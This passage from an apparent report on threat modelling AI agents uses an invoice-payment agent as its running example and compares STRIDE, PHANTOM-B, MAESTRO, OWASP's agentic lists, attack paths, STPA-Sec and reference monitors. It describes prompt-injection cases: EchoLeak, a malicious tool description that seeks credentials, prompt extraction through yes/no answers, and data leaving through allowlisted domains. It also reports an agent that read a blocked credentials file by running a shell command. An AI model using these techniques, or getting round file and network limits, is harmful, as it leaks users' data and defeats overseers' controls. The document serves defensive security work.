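| The agent saves a sender's false claim as a note | Session to memory | Later invoices go wrong too | Notes name their source, expire, and have no field for account numbers | A false note can still mislead the model until it expires |
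| The payment agent assumes the invoice agent has checked everything | Agent to agent | The company pays the same invoice twice | The payment agent's code checks the invoice number and contract itself | Both agents rely on the same records |
| A PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it | Tool to host machine | An attacker obtains the server's credentials | The program runs in a sandbox without credentials or network access | The sandbox may have a flaw |
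| An update to the PDF program contains malicious code | Supply chain to organisation | The program alters the amounts it extracts | Staff review updates, and code compares amounts with contracts | Small alterations get through |

In five of the ten rows, code relies on the company's own records and ignores or double-checks the model's output. AWS suggests prioritizing controls that recur in this way, since one well-made control then reduces several risks. Relying on the supplier records also makes them a more attractive target, because anyone who can edit them can redirect payments.

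The STRIDE checklist reveals more threats. Under denial of service, somebody could send thousands of long invoices and run up the bill for the model. The loop in *SoK*'s reference design stops when a budget runs out, and a similar limit on each email and each sender would contain the cost. Under repudiation, the draft keeps no log connecting a payment to the email behind it, so nobody could later establish why the company paid. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context and marking where untrusted data influenced an output.

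Logs also help meet another of AWS's rules, that every threat should ideally have at least one control to prevent it and one to detect it. Most of the mitigations in the table only prevent threats. For the changed bank details, a daily list of first payments to new accounts would give the finance manager a chance to stop or recall a fraudulent one.

### An invoice with new bank details

The bank-details fraud needs no technical skill, and fraudsters used it on human clerks long before AI agents existed. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a printing firm that the company already uses. The fraudster asks for a plausible amount and writes at the bottom that the firm has changed banks.

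In the first draft of the design, the spam filter lets the email through because its text is ordinary. If the fraudster has broken into the printer's own mailbox, the sender's address is genuine too. The model looks up the contract and finds that the amount fits. It also finds that the account number differs from the supplier record, but the email gives a reason, and a sensible reader might conclude that the record is out of date. The model requests a payment to the new account. The request passes schema validation because the number is valid, and the payment agent queues the payment. The clerk who reviews the queue sees a familiar supplier and an expected amount, and releases the payment.

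Meanwhile the agent has saved a note that the printer changed banks. When the real printer next sends an invoice with the old account number, the note may lead the model to replace that number with the fraudster's. The fraudster would then receive a second payment without sending another email.

A filter for injected instructions would probably miss this email, since nothing in it is addressed to a model. A more capable model would detect more warning signs, but it couldn't tell from the email alone whether the change of bank is real, because a genuine notice and a fraudulent one can look exactly the same.

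The fix is to keep the account number out of the model's output. The request to the payment agent contains a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, but no account field. The payment agent's code takes the account from the supplier record, which neither agent can edit. If an invoice shows a different account, the orchestrator holds it and opens a task for a clerk. The clerk phones the supplier on the number already in the record, because the number in the email may belong to the fraudster. If the agent misses the new account number, the payment goes to the old account, which is inconvenient if the supplier really did change accounts, but the money isn't stolen.

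The remaining risks mostly involve people. A busy clerk may skip the call, or someone may have changed the phone number in the record a month earlier. The clerk who releases the queue is a weaker safeguard than the phone call because nothing in the queue would reveal the fraud.

Answering the fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", requires tests. One test sends the fraudulent invoice to a copy of the system and confirms that the queued payment goes to the account on record. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single pass proves little. A better test replaces the model with a short script that always produces the tool call a fraudster would want, including an extra field with the fraudster's account number. Any resulting payment must still go to the account on record. This test gives the same result every time and remains valid when the company changes models.

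### Which threats come first

Few teams can deal with ten threats at once. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied each threat's impact by its likelihood and started with the largest result. Microsoft says this doesn't work for systems at massive scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It instead prioritizes threats by impact and uses likelihood to help decide how to respond.

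Suppose the first draft of the agent pays the wrong account once in every million invoices, through simple error. The company handles 24,000 invoices a year, so it should expect one wrong payment about every 42 years. If a software firm sells the same agent to 5,000 companies of this size, they will together process 120 million invoices a year, and the firm should expect 120 wrong payments a year, or roughly one every three days.

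The estimate also depends on whether "one in a million" is the failure rate per invoice or per tool call. *ToolMinimize* gives 5 to 20 tool calls for a single request. If the failure can occur at any call and each invoice takes 20 calls, the single company's figure rises to 0.48 wrong payments a year, or about one every two years.

Multiplying impact by likelihood can also rank trivial problems above serious ones. If a wrong payment costs £40,000, the single company's expected loss at a likelihood of 0.024 a year is £960. If 5% of the agent's replies are confusing enough to cost £5 each in a clerk's time, those 1,200 replies cost £6,000 a year. By this measure, the company should fix the replies before the payments.

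Multiplication is only part of the problem, because the software firm would have seen its 120 wrong payments if it had also multiplied by the number of invoices. A better reason for Microsoft's rule is that the likelihood is usually a guess, and attackers can change it. A rate measured on ordinary mail only measures accidents, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to all 5,000 companies on the same afternoon.

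Others still consider likelihood when ranking threats. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* tells employees to put the most likely and impactful threats first, partly because people can easily think up an overwhelming number of obscure ones. This is a reasonable concern about ranking by impact alone, since people can imagine a huge loss from almost any flaw in an agent with access to payments.

The second half of Microsoft's advice is easier to apply. A system can escalate rare but severe failures to a person, but frequent failures need automatic controls. If ten suppliers a month announce new bank details, clerks can phone all ten. If 100 invoices a month don't match the contract amount, it makes more sense for code to hold them and send a standard query.

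Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. The invoice agent must never pay an account that isn't in the supplier records, edit those records, or send contract text outside the company. Ordinary code has to enforce these limits. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking it. Free-form replies to suppliers are an obvious candidate, because templates would serve most of the same purposes.

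According to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, these controls add complexity, slow responses, and create extra work on logs, reviews and approvals. Some risk remains even with them, which Microsoft regards as expected in systems whose behaviour varies. That seems right, but the decision to accept the remaining risk belongs to someone responsible for the company's money, such as the finance director, and the threat model should record that person's name.

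### Owners, tests and revisions

OWASP SAMM, a scheme for assessing how well an organisation builds security into its software, recommends involving product owners, architects, security testers and "security champions" in threat modelling. The invoice agent's team should also invite a finance clerk, who knows how suppliers announce a change of bank in practice and how carefully staff check the eightieth payment on a Friday afternoon.

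Developers are usually comfortable with the diagram but less comfortable with the threats. In *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*, a developer's account of Shostack's training course, Yun (2026) describes people who write down SQL injection and cross-site scripting and then get stuck, so the security experts take over. Yun also notes that a manager may put an agreed fix in the backlog because a release is due.

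At AWS, a team must have a threat model before the company's application security process can start. A "Security Guardian" helps write it, but the people closest to the application should own it. AWS turns threats into automated tests that run in its build pipeline, and also uses them to decide what penetration testers should attack. It also recommends a retrospective on the threat modelling.

GitLab puts more weight on following up. Each threat gets an issue in the company's tracker, with a named person and a due date. The project manager receives each issue first and passes it on. A table links the threats to their tests or issues. For the invoice agent, the row for changed bank details would link to the two tests and to the task of removing the account field.

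Security specialists are scarce, so large organisations have started to draft threat models with AI. TUI, a tourism group, built such a system on Amazon's AI services for more than 100 product teams. AWS, which sells those services, says the system cut threat modelling time by up to 70%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the drafts miss threats that a specialist would have found. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, finds many of the system's design decisions interesting, though much of the published detail is specific to TUI's implementation. In June 2026, AWS released a preview of its own tool, which drafts STRIDE threat models from design documents or source code (AWS, 2026).

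GitLab now has an agent draft most of its threat models, but describes the output as "never final". The developer confirms each threat before it goes into the draft. The feature's team then compares the draft with how the feature works, removes false positives and adds what the agent missed, and the security team reviews the result. GitLab reports that smaller models produce noticeably weaker coverage. Even a strong model can only use the information it receives, and neither the source code nor the design documents describe the clerk's Friday afternoon.

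A threat model goes out of date as the system changes. AWS reopens one when new intelligence about threats arrives, when a feature significantly changes the data flows, and when a feature affects security functions such as authentication or logging. GitLab adds the case where a feature stays the same but runs in a new environment. For an agent, four kinds of change should reopen it:

- **A new tool.** The team goes through every source of text again and asks what it could now cause.
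- **A new data source.** The team asks who can write to it and which tools its text could influence.
- **A new model.** Limits in code still hold, but the team reruns the tests and estimates again how often the model misreads amounts.
- **A new permission.** The team looks for mitigations that worked only because the agent lacked it.

OWASP SAMM advises organisations new to threat modelling to examine only the newly added functions when an application changes. This saves time with ordinary software but is risky with an agent. Suppose the team adds a web search tool so that the invoice agent can check suppliers' addresses, and leaves the mailbox and contract lookup unchanged. Hidden text in an invoice can now make the model put contract prices into a search query, and the reply templates don't prevent this. A team that examined only the search tool could miss this risk, because the tool looks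 harmless on its own.

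## Three views on method: established, agent-specific and system-wide analysis

Practitioners disagree about which method would lead a team to notice that a harmless-looking search tool can leak a company's contract prices. Some would keep STRIDE and data flow diagrams and add a short list of questions about language models. Others think agents differ enough from earlier software to need their own framework. Still other engineers distrust any list of parts and threats, old or new, because many failures come from how the parts interact.

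### Eight prompts for an established method

One view favours keeping the established methods because an agent is mostly ordinary software. A stolen password or an altered record is the same threat whether or not a model is involved, and STRIDE already covers it. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), teams need a lot of training to work through the existing AI catalogues, then rediscover threats that STRIDE would have found and produce other findings that are too academic to act on.

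*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) therefore adds only eight prompts, one for each letter of the name. The team goes through them for every model in its diagram.

| Prompt | What the team looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ways for an outsider to direct the model | An expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who always approved claims that broke the rules. |
| Hallucination | Output at odds with facts, arithmetic or common sense | The model cites an article that doesn't exist. |
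| Anthropomorphization | Parts of the design that assume the model behaves like a person | A developer expects "do not do X" to work as it would on an employee. |
| Non-explainability | Decisions that somebody will have to justify | A company can't explain why its system chose one job applicant over another. |
| Training issues | Bad training data, planted or accidental | About 250 planted documents make a model respond to a chosen phrase. |
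| Over-reliance | Output that people accept because checking it costs time or money | Code written by a model goes live without tests or review. |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that nobody did | A team rushes out software that none of its members understand. |
| Biases | Skewed answers that matter for this use | A hiring system favours men for a job that women do equally well. |

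These are prompts rather than categories, so a threat that fits none or several of them is still a good find. *Why PHANTOM-B?* contrasts the prompts with a vulnerability list, which describes what goes wrong with models in general and can't be used to predict how a team's own design will fail. Shostack claims that a team can apply the prompts to any deployment in under an hour.

The prompts are only for those who call a model, whether they rent it or run it on their own machines. Callers can't change the training data, but they can consider the data's weaknesses when choosing a model. Shostack deliberately leaves out defences because other publications cover them amply and they change faster than the threats. A team that finishes the exercise has a list of problems and has to look elsewhere for answers to the third question, what to do about them.

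None of the eight prompts mentions memory or messages between agents. Shostack would say that STRIDE covers those, since a memory is a data store and data stores can be tampered with. This works if the analyst realises that a stranger can use an email to tamper with a memory through the model, without breaking into the store. An experienced analyst probably would, but a developer new to STRIDE might not.

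The white paper also rates competing approaches. It rates the effort of learning MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as "high", and the effort of using it as "high" too. It rates OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications as easy to learn but low on unique threats, because two entries, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, fall under STRIDE's information disclosure category. That criticism applies to the 2025 list, which OWASP (2026) replaced two months after the white paper came out.

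These ratings are one competitor's opinion, since Shostack's firm sells training in threat modelling, and the paper gives no data for any of the scores. It rates the effort needed to learn MAESTRO, the best-known framework built for agents, as "very high" because MAESTRO doesn't follow the four questions, but three of the framework's five ratings are "not evaluated".

### Frameworks built for agents

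Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) reviews six existing methods and finds each useful but incomplete. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point, but says it does not cover poisoned training data, agents whose goals depart from their intended purpose, or agents that collude, such as trading agents that manipulate a market together. Huang argues that people find the threats their method names, so they will miss these if they use a method that leaves them out.

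MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

| Layer | Contents | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Someone plants false material in the documents the agent retrieves. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code. |
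| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one server to others. |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data. |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that run through all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI system that looks for attacks. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate service. |

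After listing threats within each layer, the team looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the servers (layer 4), reaches a running agent and puts malicious data in its data store (layer 2). The model is trained on that data in its next update, which compromises it (layer 1). The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and keeps monitoring. These steps overlap heavily with the four questions, so the "very high" rating seems harsh.

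Shostack's complaint about relevance is fairer. Several of the listed threats, such as working out whether a particular record was in the training data, are mainly for the model's developer to address, and a company that rents a model can do little about them. The layers are also organised by technology rather than by attack, and none of the seven lists names prompt injection. Huang mentions it later, as the main threat to chat agents that accept any kind of input.

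OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats but follows no single method, partly because methods can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers ordinary machine-learning threats. OWASP nevertheless calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, and starts from the same four questions as Shostack. A team answers six further questions to find out which threats apply to its agent.

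| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide for itself which steps to take? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions nobody can trace |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false statements that build on one another |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse; excess privileges; exhausted resources; unexpected code execution; abuse of the protocols that link agents and tools; compromised suppliers |
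| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation of users or agents |
| Does it need people to do its job? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
| Does it depend on several agents? | Poisoned messages; people exploiting trust between agents; rogue agents |

This is the best argument for a list specific to agents. A developer can answer six questions in minutes, and one who has never heard of memory poisoning will learn that it exists. OWASP also gives scenarios for each threat. In one, injected text makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and the user makes the transfer, much as in the invoice fraud. Some scenarios come from real incidents, such as one in which an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into Amazon's Q coding agent and Amazon unknowingly published it. Many others are hypothetical, and OWASP doesn't always say which.

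OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the taxonomy to systems in which several agents work together. A separate, much longer playbook combines this guide with MAESTRO. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* numbers OWASP's original threats T1 to T15 and adds T16 to T47, sorted by layer. OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17, so a team that cites either number should say which document it means. The playbook also includes a quickstart intended to give MAESTRO users a minimal threat model in 30 minutes, which suggests that MAESTRO's supporters are aware of complaints about the effort it requires.

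In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications with help from more than 100 contributors. The entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list gives busy teams a place to start and common names for the risks, but it isn't a procedure for analysing a system. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), released in November, is a guide to building and defending agents. It covers what Shostack leaves out, including architecture, access controls, protection while the agent runs, and testing.

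### Attack paths

Christian Schneider, a security architect who reviews agents for companies, keeps finding threat models in which every component looks fine. In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), he imagines a STRIDE review of an assistant like the one in the EchoLeak attack. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, the model has access controls, and the tools check permissions. Each component passes the review, but one email can still make the assistant leak confidential data. Schneider argues that component reviews treat attacks as isolated events, although attackers plan campaigns in which each step prepares the next.

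Schneider's remedy is to follow the attacker's text through five zones: inputs, planning, tool use, memory, and messages between agents. The team picks an entry point, such as a PDF that the agent will summarise, and asks at every step what the text could cause, what would stop it, and what happens if that defence fails. The team draws the most dangerous routes as attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the conditions it requires.

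Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 conference talk, gives the example of stealing a programmer's credentials through a malicious tool. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The programmer installs the tool.
2. Its instructions reach the model, perhaps in a tool description that claims a security audit requires the contents of secret files.
3. The tool's process can read the credentials.
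4. The agent has some way to send them out.

Preventing any one of these conditions stops the attack. However, the fourth can be met in several ways, including through a direct connection, an image in the chat window or a permitted website that passes data on. Blocking one route achieves little while the others remain open.

Teams can also add probabilities to a tree. Schneider's examples are a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail, meant to keep the agent to its original goal, that blocks about 70%. If the two fail independently, 4.5% of attempts get past both (0.15 × 0.30), and an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If wording that gets past the classifier always gets past the guardrail too, 15% of attempts succeed. Few teams know which case applies to them, so the tree is more useful for comparing controls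 than for predicting losses.

Schneider's case against STRIDE is weaker than it first appears. Schneider's imagined review passes the retrieval step because the system places "no direct trust in retrieved content", but EchoLeak worked because the model followed instructions in a retrieved email. The review also omits the browser, which sent the data out. A good data flow diagram would have included it, and Microsoft engineers warned in 2006 that threats often appear only when components are joined. Schneider grants much of this, recommends adding attack paths to STRIDE, and says EchoLeak no longer looks compliant if a team applies STRIDE to the whole path.

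Schneider's method also uses the other frameworks, with OWASP's Top 10 naming the threats on a tree and MAESTRO's layers serving as a final check for parts the team forgot. A table that OWASP published in May 2026 then links each named risk to AIUC-1, an agent standard with about fifty requirements that outside auditors check. OWASP cautions that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", and has flagged eight gaps in the standard. If a control falls into one of those gaps, Schneider records the attack path as the reason for it, so that nobody later removes it because the standard doesn't include it.

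### Losses and control actions

Unlike an attack path, STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) doesn't require an attacker. William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT described the approach in *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (2013). It extends a method from safety engineering, which is usually concerned with accidents. Its supporters argue that analysts should start from the disaster, because a system can cause one even when every component meets its specification.

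The analysis has four steps. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback they receive. Third, it checks each command for unsafe control actions, meaning circumstances in which giving or withholding the command could lead to a loss. Finally, it works out what could cause each unsafe control action and sets constraints to prevent it.

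Suppose an agent sends email for a sales manager. The losses are that one customer's confidential terms reach another customer, and that a customer acts on wrong or missing information. The manager instructs the agent, the agent commands the mail server, and the server reports back that it has accepted a message. The third step produces this row:

| Command | Unsafe if the agent doesn't give it | Unsafe if the agent gives it | Unsafe timing or order | Unsafe duration |
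|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | A customer never hears that a price offer is about to expire. | One customer's terms go to another. | A quotation goes out before the manager has corrected it. | A mailing to 400 customers continues after the manager cancels it. |

For the second cell, the fourth step is to work out why the agent might send terms to the wrong customer. An outsider may have emailed it instructions to do so, but two customers may also have similar names, or a summary in the context may have mixed up their details. An analyst tracing attacks would have looked only for the first cause. The server's feedback wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it confirms only that the server accepted the message. One constraint covers all three causes: before anything goes out, code compares the customer number on the attachment with the one on the recipient's record.

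The method takes a lot of work. For an agent with 20 tools, each with a single command, a team has to fill in 80 cells before it considers combinations of commands. The method also supplies no list of attacks, so a team that doesn't know about hidden instructions in tool descriptions won't learn about them from the control structure. The method makes most sense for the few actions whose consequences a company can't reverse.

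### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued joint guidance on agents that draws on all three views. They advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. They also tell organisations to base threat models on current taxonomies for agents, naming OWASP's GenAI project and MITRE ATLAS. They call component-level analysis "insufficient" and recommend STPA and STPA-Sec, along with a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

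The agencies say some attacks specific to agents may be missing from both the taxonomies and industry reports, because OWASP's 2025 LLM list and ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses in models, while the reports emphasise misuse of AI platforms. They want organisations to use threat models to produce scenarios for testing agents, including unusual ones, and to update their risk models as attackers change their methods. Until methods and standards mature, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

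The agencies don't explain in their guidance how to divide a team's time between these methods or which to prioritise. A bank with a security department can probably use all of them, but a company with two developers can't.

### Evidence on what the methods find

A good way to choose between the methods would be to have similar teams analyse the same agent, each using a different method, and count the real threats they find, the false ones they report and the hours they spend. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of PHANTOM-B, MAESTRO, OWASP's taxonomy, attack paths and STPA-Sec.

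In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a software system. Most of the threats the students reported were valid, but they overlooked more than half of those they should have found. This suggests that teams should worry first about the threats they have missed. However, the participants were students working on conventional software, and the study didn't compare STRIDE with another method, so it can't show that a newer framework would miss fewer threats.

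The supporters of each method offer weaker kinds of evidence. Shostack reports developing and validating PHANTOM-B with large cloud companies and banks, but publishes no results. The playbook's examples, including an agent that handles expense claims, are "plausible threat scenarios", according to MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, and not real incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool called TITO that sorts threats in real agents' code by MAESTRO layer. This is closer to a test, but a list of findings doesn't show what the tool missed. Schneider explains EchoLeak well, but in hindsight, with the path to trace already known.

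Without a comparison of the methods, a team can reasonably choose by how much time each takes. STRIDE and PHANTOM-B are quick for a team that already has a diagram, and OWASP's six questions add little time. Tracing a few paths from outsiders' text to the most dangerous tools is worth another hour or two, because it is a different kind of search and may find what the lists missed. For the invoice agent's new search tool, the quickest check, which Schneider takes from Willison, is whether any one session combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta", and adding the search tool means that a session does combine all three.

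There is also little evidence on threat models drafted by language models. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* grants that such a draft may be better than no threat model, or one by untrained people. It mainly warns that the confident writing persuades readers, the tedious length bores them, and they need some skill at threat modelling to notice what is missing. Small changes to the prompt can also change the result, so a company that relies on these drafts has to build tests for them.

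Such tests take a lot of work to produce. Shostack guesses that one of them, *ACSE-Eval*, took a person-year or more. It tests whether language models can threat-model real cloud infrastructure, which doesn't settle how well they analyse agents. Shostack admits to basing doubts about accuracy partly on intuition, and models have improved a great deal since the research cited in the post, so new measurements would be more useful than more opinions.

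A company can run a small trial using a flaw that it found in one of its own systems and never published. It gives the model the old design documents and has it draft a threat model several times, with slightly different instructions each time. If only some of the drafts include the flaw, a single draft isn't enough. A famous case like EchoLeak is a poor test because the model has probably read about it. It also helps if reviewers list the threats they see before they open the draft, because a long, confidently worded list makes it harder to think of what isn't on it.

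## The view that the model gets no trust and outside code decides

The strictest view is that a system's defences may not rely on the model at all. The designer assumes the model could output anything, including the worst tool call an attacker could think of, and has ordinary code enforce every rule that matters. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as "an untrusted input/output component that may attempt arbitrary actions".

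### Models as threat actors

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, published by the security consultancy NCC Group in February 2024 under the byline nccdavid, is an early statement of this view. It considers a server of protected records that both a user interface and a language model can query. The interface checks which records each user may see. If the model can read everyone's records, perhaps to compare them, a user can try to get it to fetch records the interface would withhold. nccdavid concludes that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker.

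A model can leak secrets even when an application restricts its answers. Suppose an application asks a model whether a joke is funny and passes on only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a "joke" that instructs the model to answer "funny" if its hidden prompt starts with a letter from A to M. By submitting more such jokes, the attacker can recover the whole prompt one letter at a time.

Designers can still use a model they don't trust. In another of nccdavid's examples, a model shuts down a factory when it detects danger to life. Fixed checks for conditions known to be dangerous can stop production even if the model misses them.

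Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out is narrower and easier to apply. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is aimed at people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can secure the combination. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's official tool server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and publish changes that contained it. Some companies sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security because attackers look for the other 5%. The reliable remedy is to remove one of the three, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

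### What the outside code does

The central mechanism is a reference monitor, a program that every tool call has to pass through. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes one that works roughly like this:

1. The model proposes an action from a finite list, with arguments of fixed types.
2. A policy checker that contains no model looks up facts such as who the user is and what the session allows, then permits or denies the action.
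3. If the checker permits it, a trusted adapter builds the real call. The model never writes that call itself.

The paper represents the checker as a function σ of the action, its parameters and the context. If σ returns "deny", the action doesn't run, whatever the model wrote. This guarantee holds only if σ is correct and no call can bypass it. Google's coding tool Antigravity didn't meet the second condition. Willison reports that its file tools blocked access to a credentials file, so the model read the file with a shell command.

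The checker also has to ignore anything the model could have made up. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the monitor takes a call's permitted destination from the tool's registration and the call's purpose from the active task. It ignores retrieved documents, the model's explanations and claims of authority in the call's arguments. Adding "the finance director has approved this" to a payment request doesn't change the monitor's decision.

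Telling the model the rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them in outside code. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models explicit lists of the tools they were authorised to use and found that the models didn't reliably keep to the lists. A proxy that hid the other tools and checked each call again cut unauthorised calls to 0%. That result follows from the proxy's design, so it should hold for any model, provided the proxy's own inputs are sound.

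A monitor can also change a tool call. If a user asks about the weather near their cancer hospital, sending the hospital's address reveals a likely diagnosis, but blocking the query means the user gets no forecast. *ToolMinimize* replaces the address with the name of the city. In its tests, three older models included unnecessary private data in 81–88% of tool calls, and in 36–76% even after explicit privacy instructions.

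**Credentials** limit the damage if the monitor makes a mistake. nccdavid would give the model only the access its user has. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) limits access further, to what the task requires. Each request creates a token tied to the user and the agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and action. A run for the printing firm's invoice could then read only the printer's contract, because the contract store would reject requests for any other. But the invoice agent has no requesting user, because an email starts each run. The company therefore has to define what a run may do and can't let the email determine it.

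**Sandboxing** confines code that the model writes or runs. OpenAI points out that putting an orchestrator between the model and the computer does not by itself isolate that code. OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation calls the container "not a perfect security boundary".

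**Limits on outgoing connections** stop stolen data from leaving. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though injected text can still make an answer wrong. Willison approves because no AI system decides whether to apply the limits, so an attacker can't persuade one to lift them. Limits can still be set wrongly, and Willison has collected several examples.

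| Product | What the rule allowed | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | Images from a domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and received sales leads |
| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | A site that logs incoming requests | An attacker could read the log |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | Anthropic's own interface for developers | The agent could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
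| Claude chat (July 2026) | Links on pages the agent had already fetched | A site with a page for each letter had the agent spell out the user's name |

**Removing capabilities during a session** applies David C's rule that a model's privileges drop when it reads a stranger's text. Once an email is in the context, the orchestrator disables every tool that the email must not influence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) similarly recommends closing all outgoing channels after the agent reads confidential data. The tools must stay off until a new session begins with an empty context, because the email remains in the old one. The method is crude, because a harmless newsletter disables as many tools as an attack would. Labels on individual pieces of data allow finer rules.

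### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this approach into a decision rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in the same session shouldn't operate autonomously. It needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

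The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads email from anyone, sees contracts and supplier records, and sends replies and payment requests. The team can try removing each one in turn.

| Remove | Change to the invoice agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accept email only from known suppliers | A fraudster may control a supplier's mailbox |
| B | Take away the contracts and supplier records | The agent can't check the invoice |
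| C | Send fixed replies to addresses on record, and have a clerk release payments | The clerk may approve without looking |

*AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries* (Rebholz, 2025) raises the difficulties with A and C using Meta's example of an email assistant. Restricting C still suits the invoice agent best, and the templates and payment controls from its threat model already impose most of that restriction. Taking the account number from the supplier record reliably validates where the money goes, but not the amount or whether the company owes anything.

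The rule applies to one session at a time, but the agent's notes can carry a sender's claim into later sessions. The team should therefore treat the notes as untrusted input too.

Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of injection, such as a misleading answer. It adds that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

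In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because property C includes changing things, whereas the trifecta covers only data theft. But Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", when an agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text determines what it changes. Meta agreed and relabelled the diagram.

### What the trusted computing base must contain

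If outside code makes the decisions, the model should be outside the trusted computing base. *SoK* calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but includes the model's weights and system prompt in that base. The base also includes the software that runs and confines tools, the systems that store secrets and issue credentials, and the pipeline and stores behind the company's own retrieval documents.

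It is hard to treat the model as untrusted while counting its weights as part of the trusted computing base. If outside code stops every harmful output, an attacker who replaces the weights gains nothing, so the weights don't belong in the base. They belong there only if the system still relies on the model for some of the security.

The solution is to ask separately for each security property whether the model is in the trusted computing base. The best test of the invoice agent replaced the model with a script that always requests what a fraudster would want. Money still goes only to accounts on record, so the model is outside the base for that property. But suppose the company also wants the agent to hold any invoice that a colleague has disputed by email, and only the model reads those emails. The script would queue the disputed invoice, so the model is in the base for this property. If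 the rule about disputes exists only in the system prompt, the prompt is in the base too. A team that describes its model as untrusted should be able to list the properties that still hold when such a script replaces the model.

The base is still large without the model. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, but other code translates policies for the core and connects it to the tools, and that code must also work correctly. The records the monitor consults must be right too. If someone compromises a directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still use the wrong address. *Prompts Don't Protect* likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the issuer of login tokens or the registry of tools. For the invoice agent, the base includes the supplier records and the procedure clerks follow to change them.

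### Flaws in the code that decides

The code around a model can have ordinary bugs. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such bugs in agents that run on a user's own machine. They tested one project, OpenClaw, and mention a second agent, Nanobot, only as an example.

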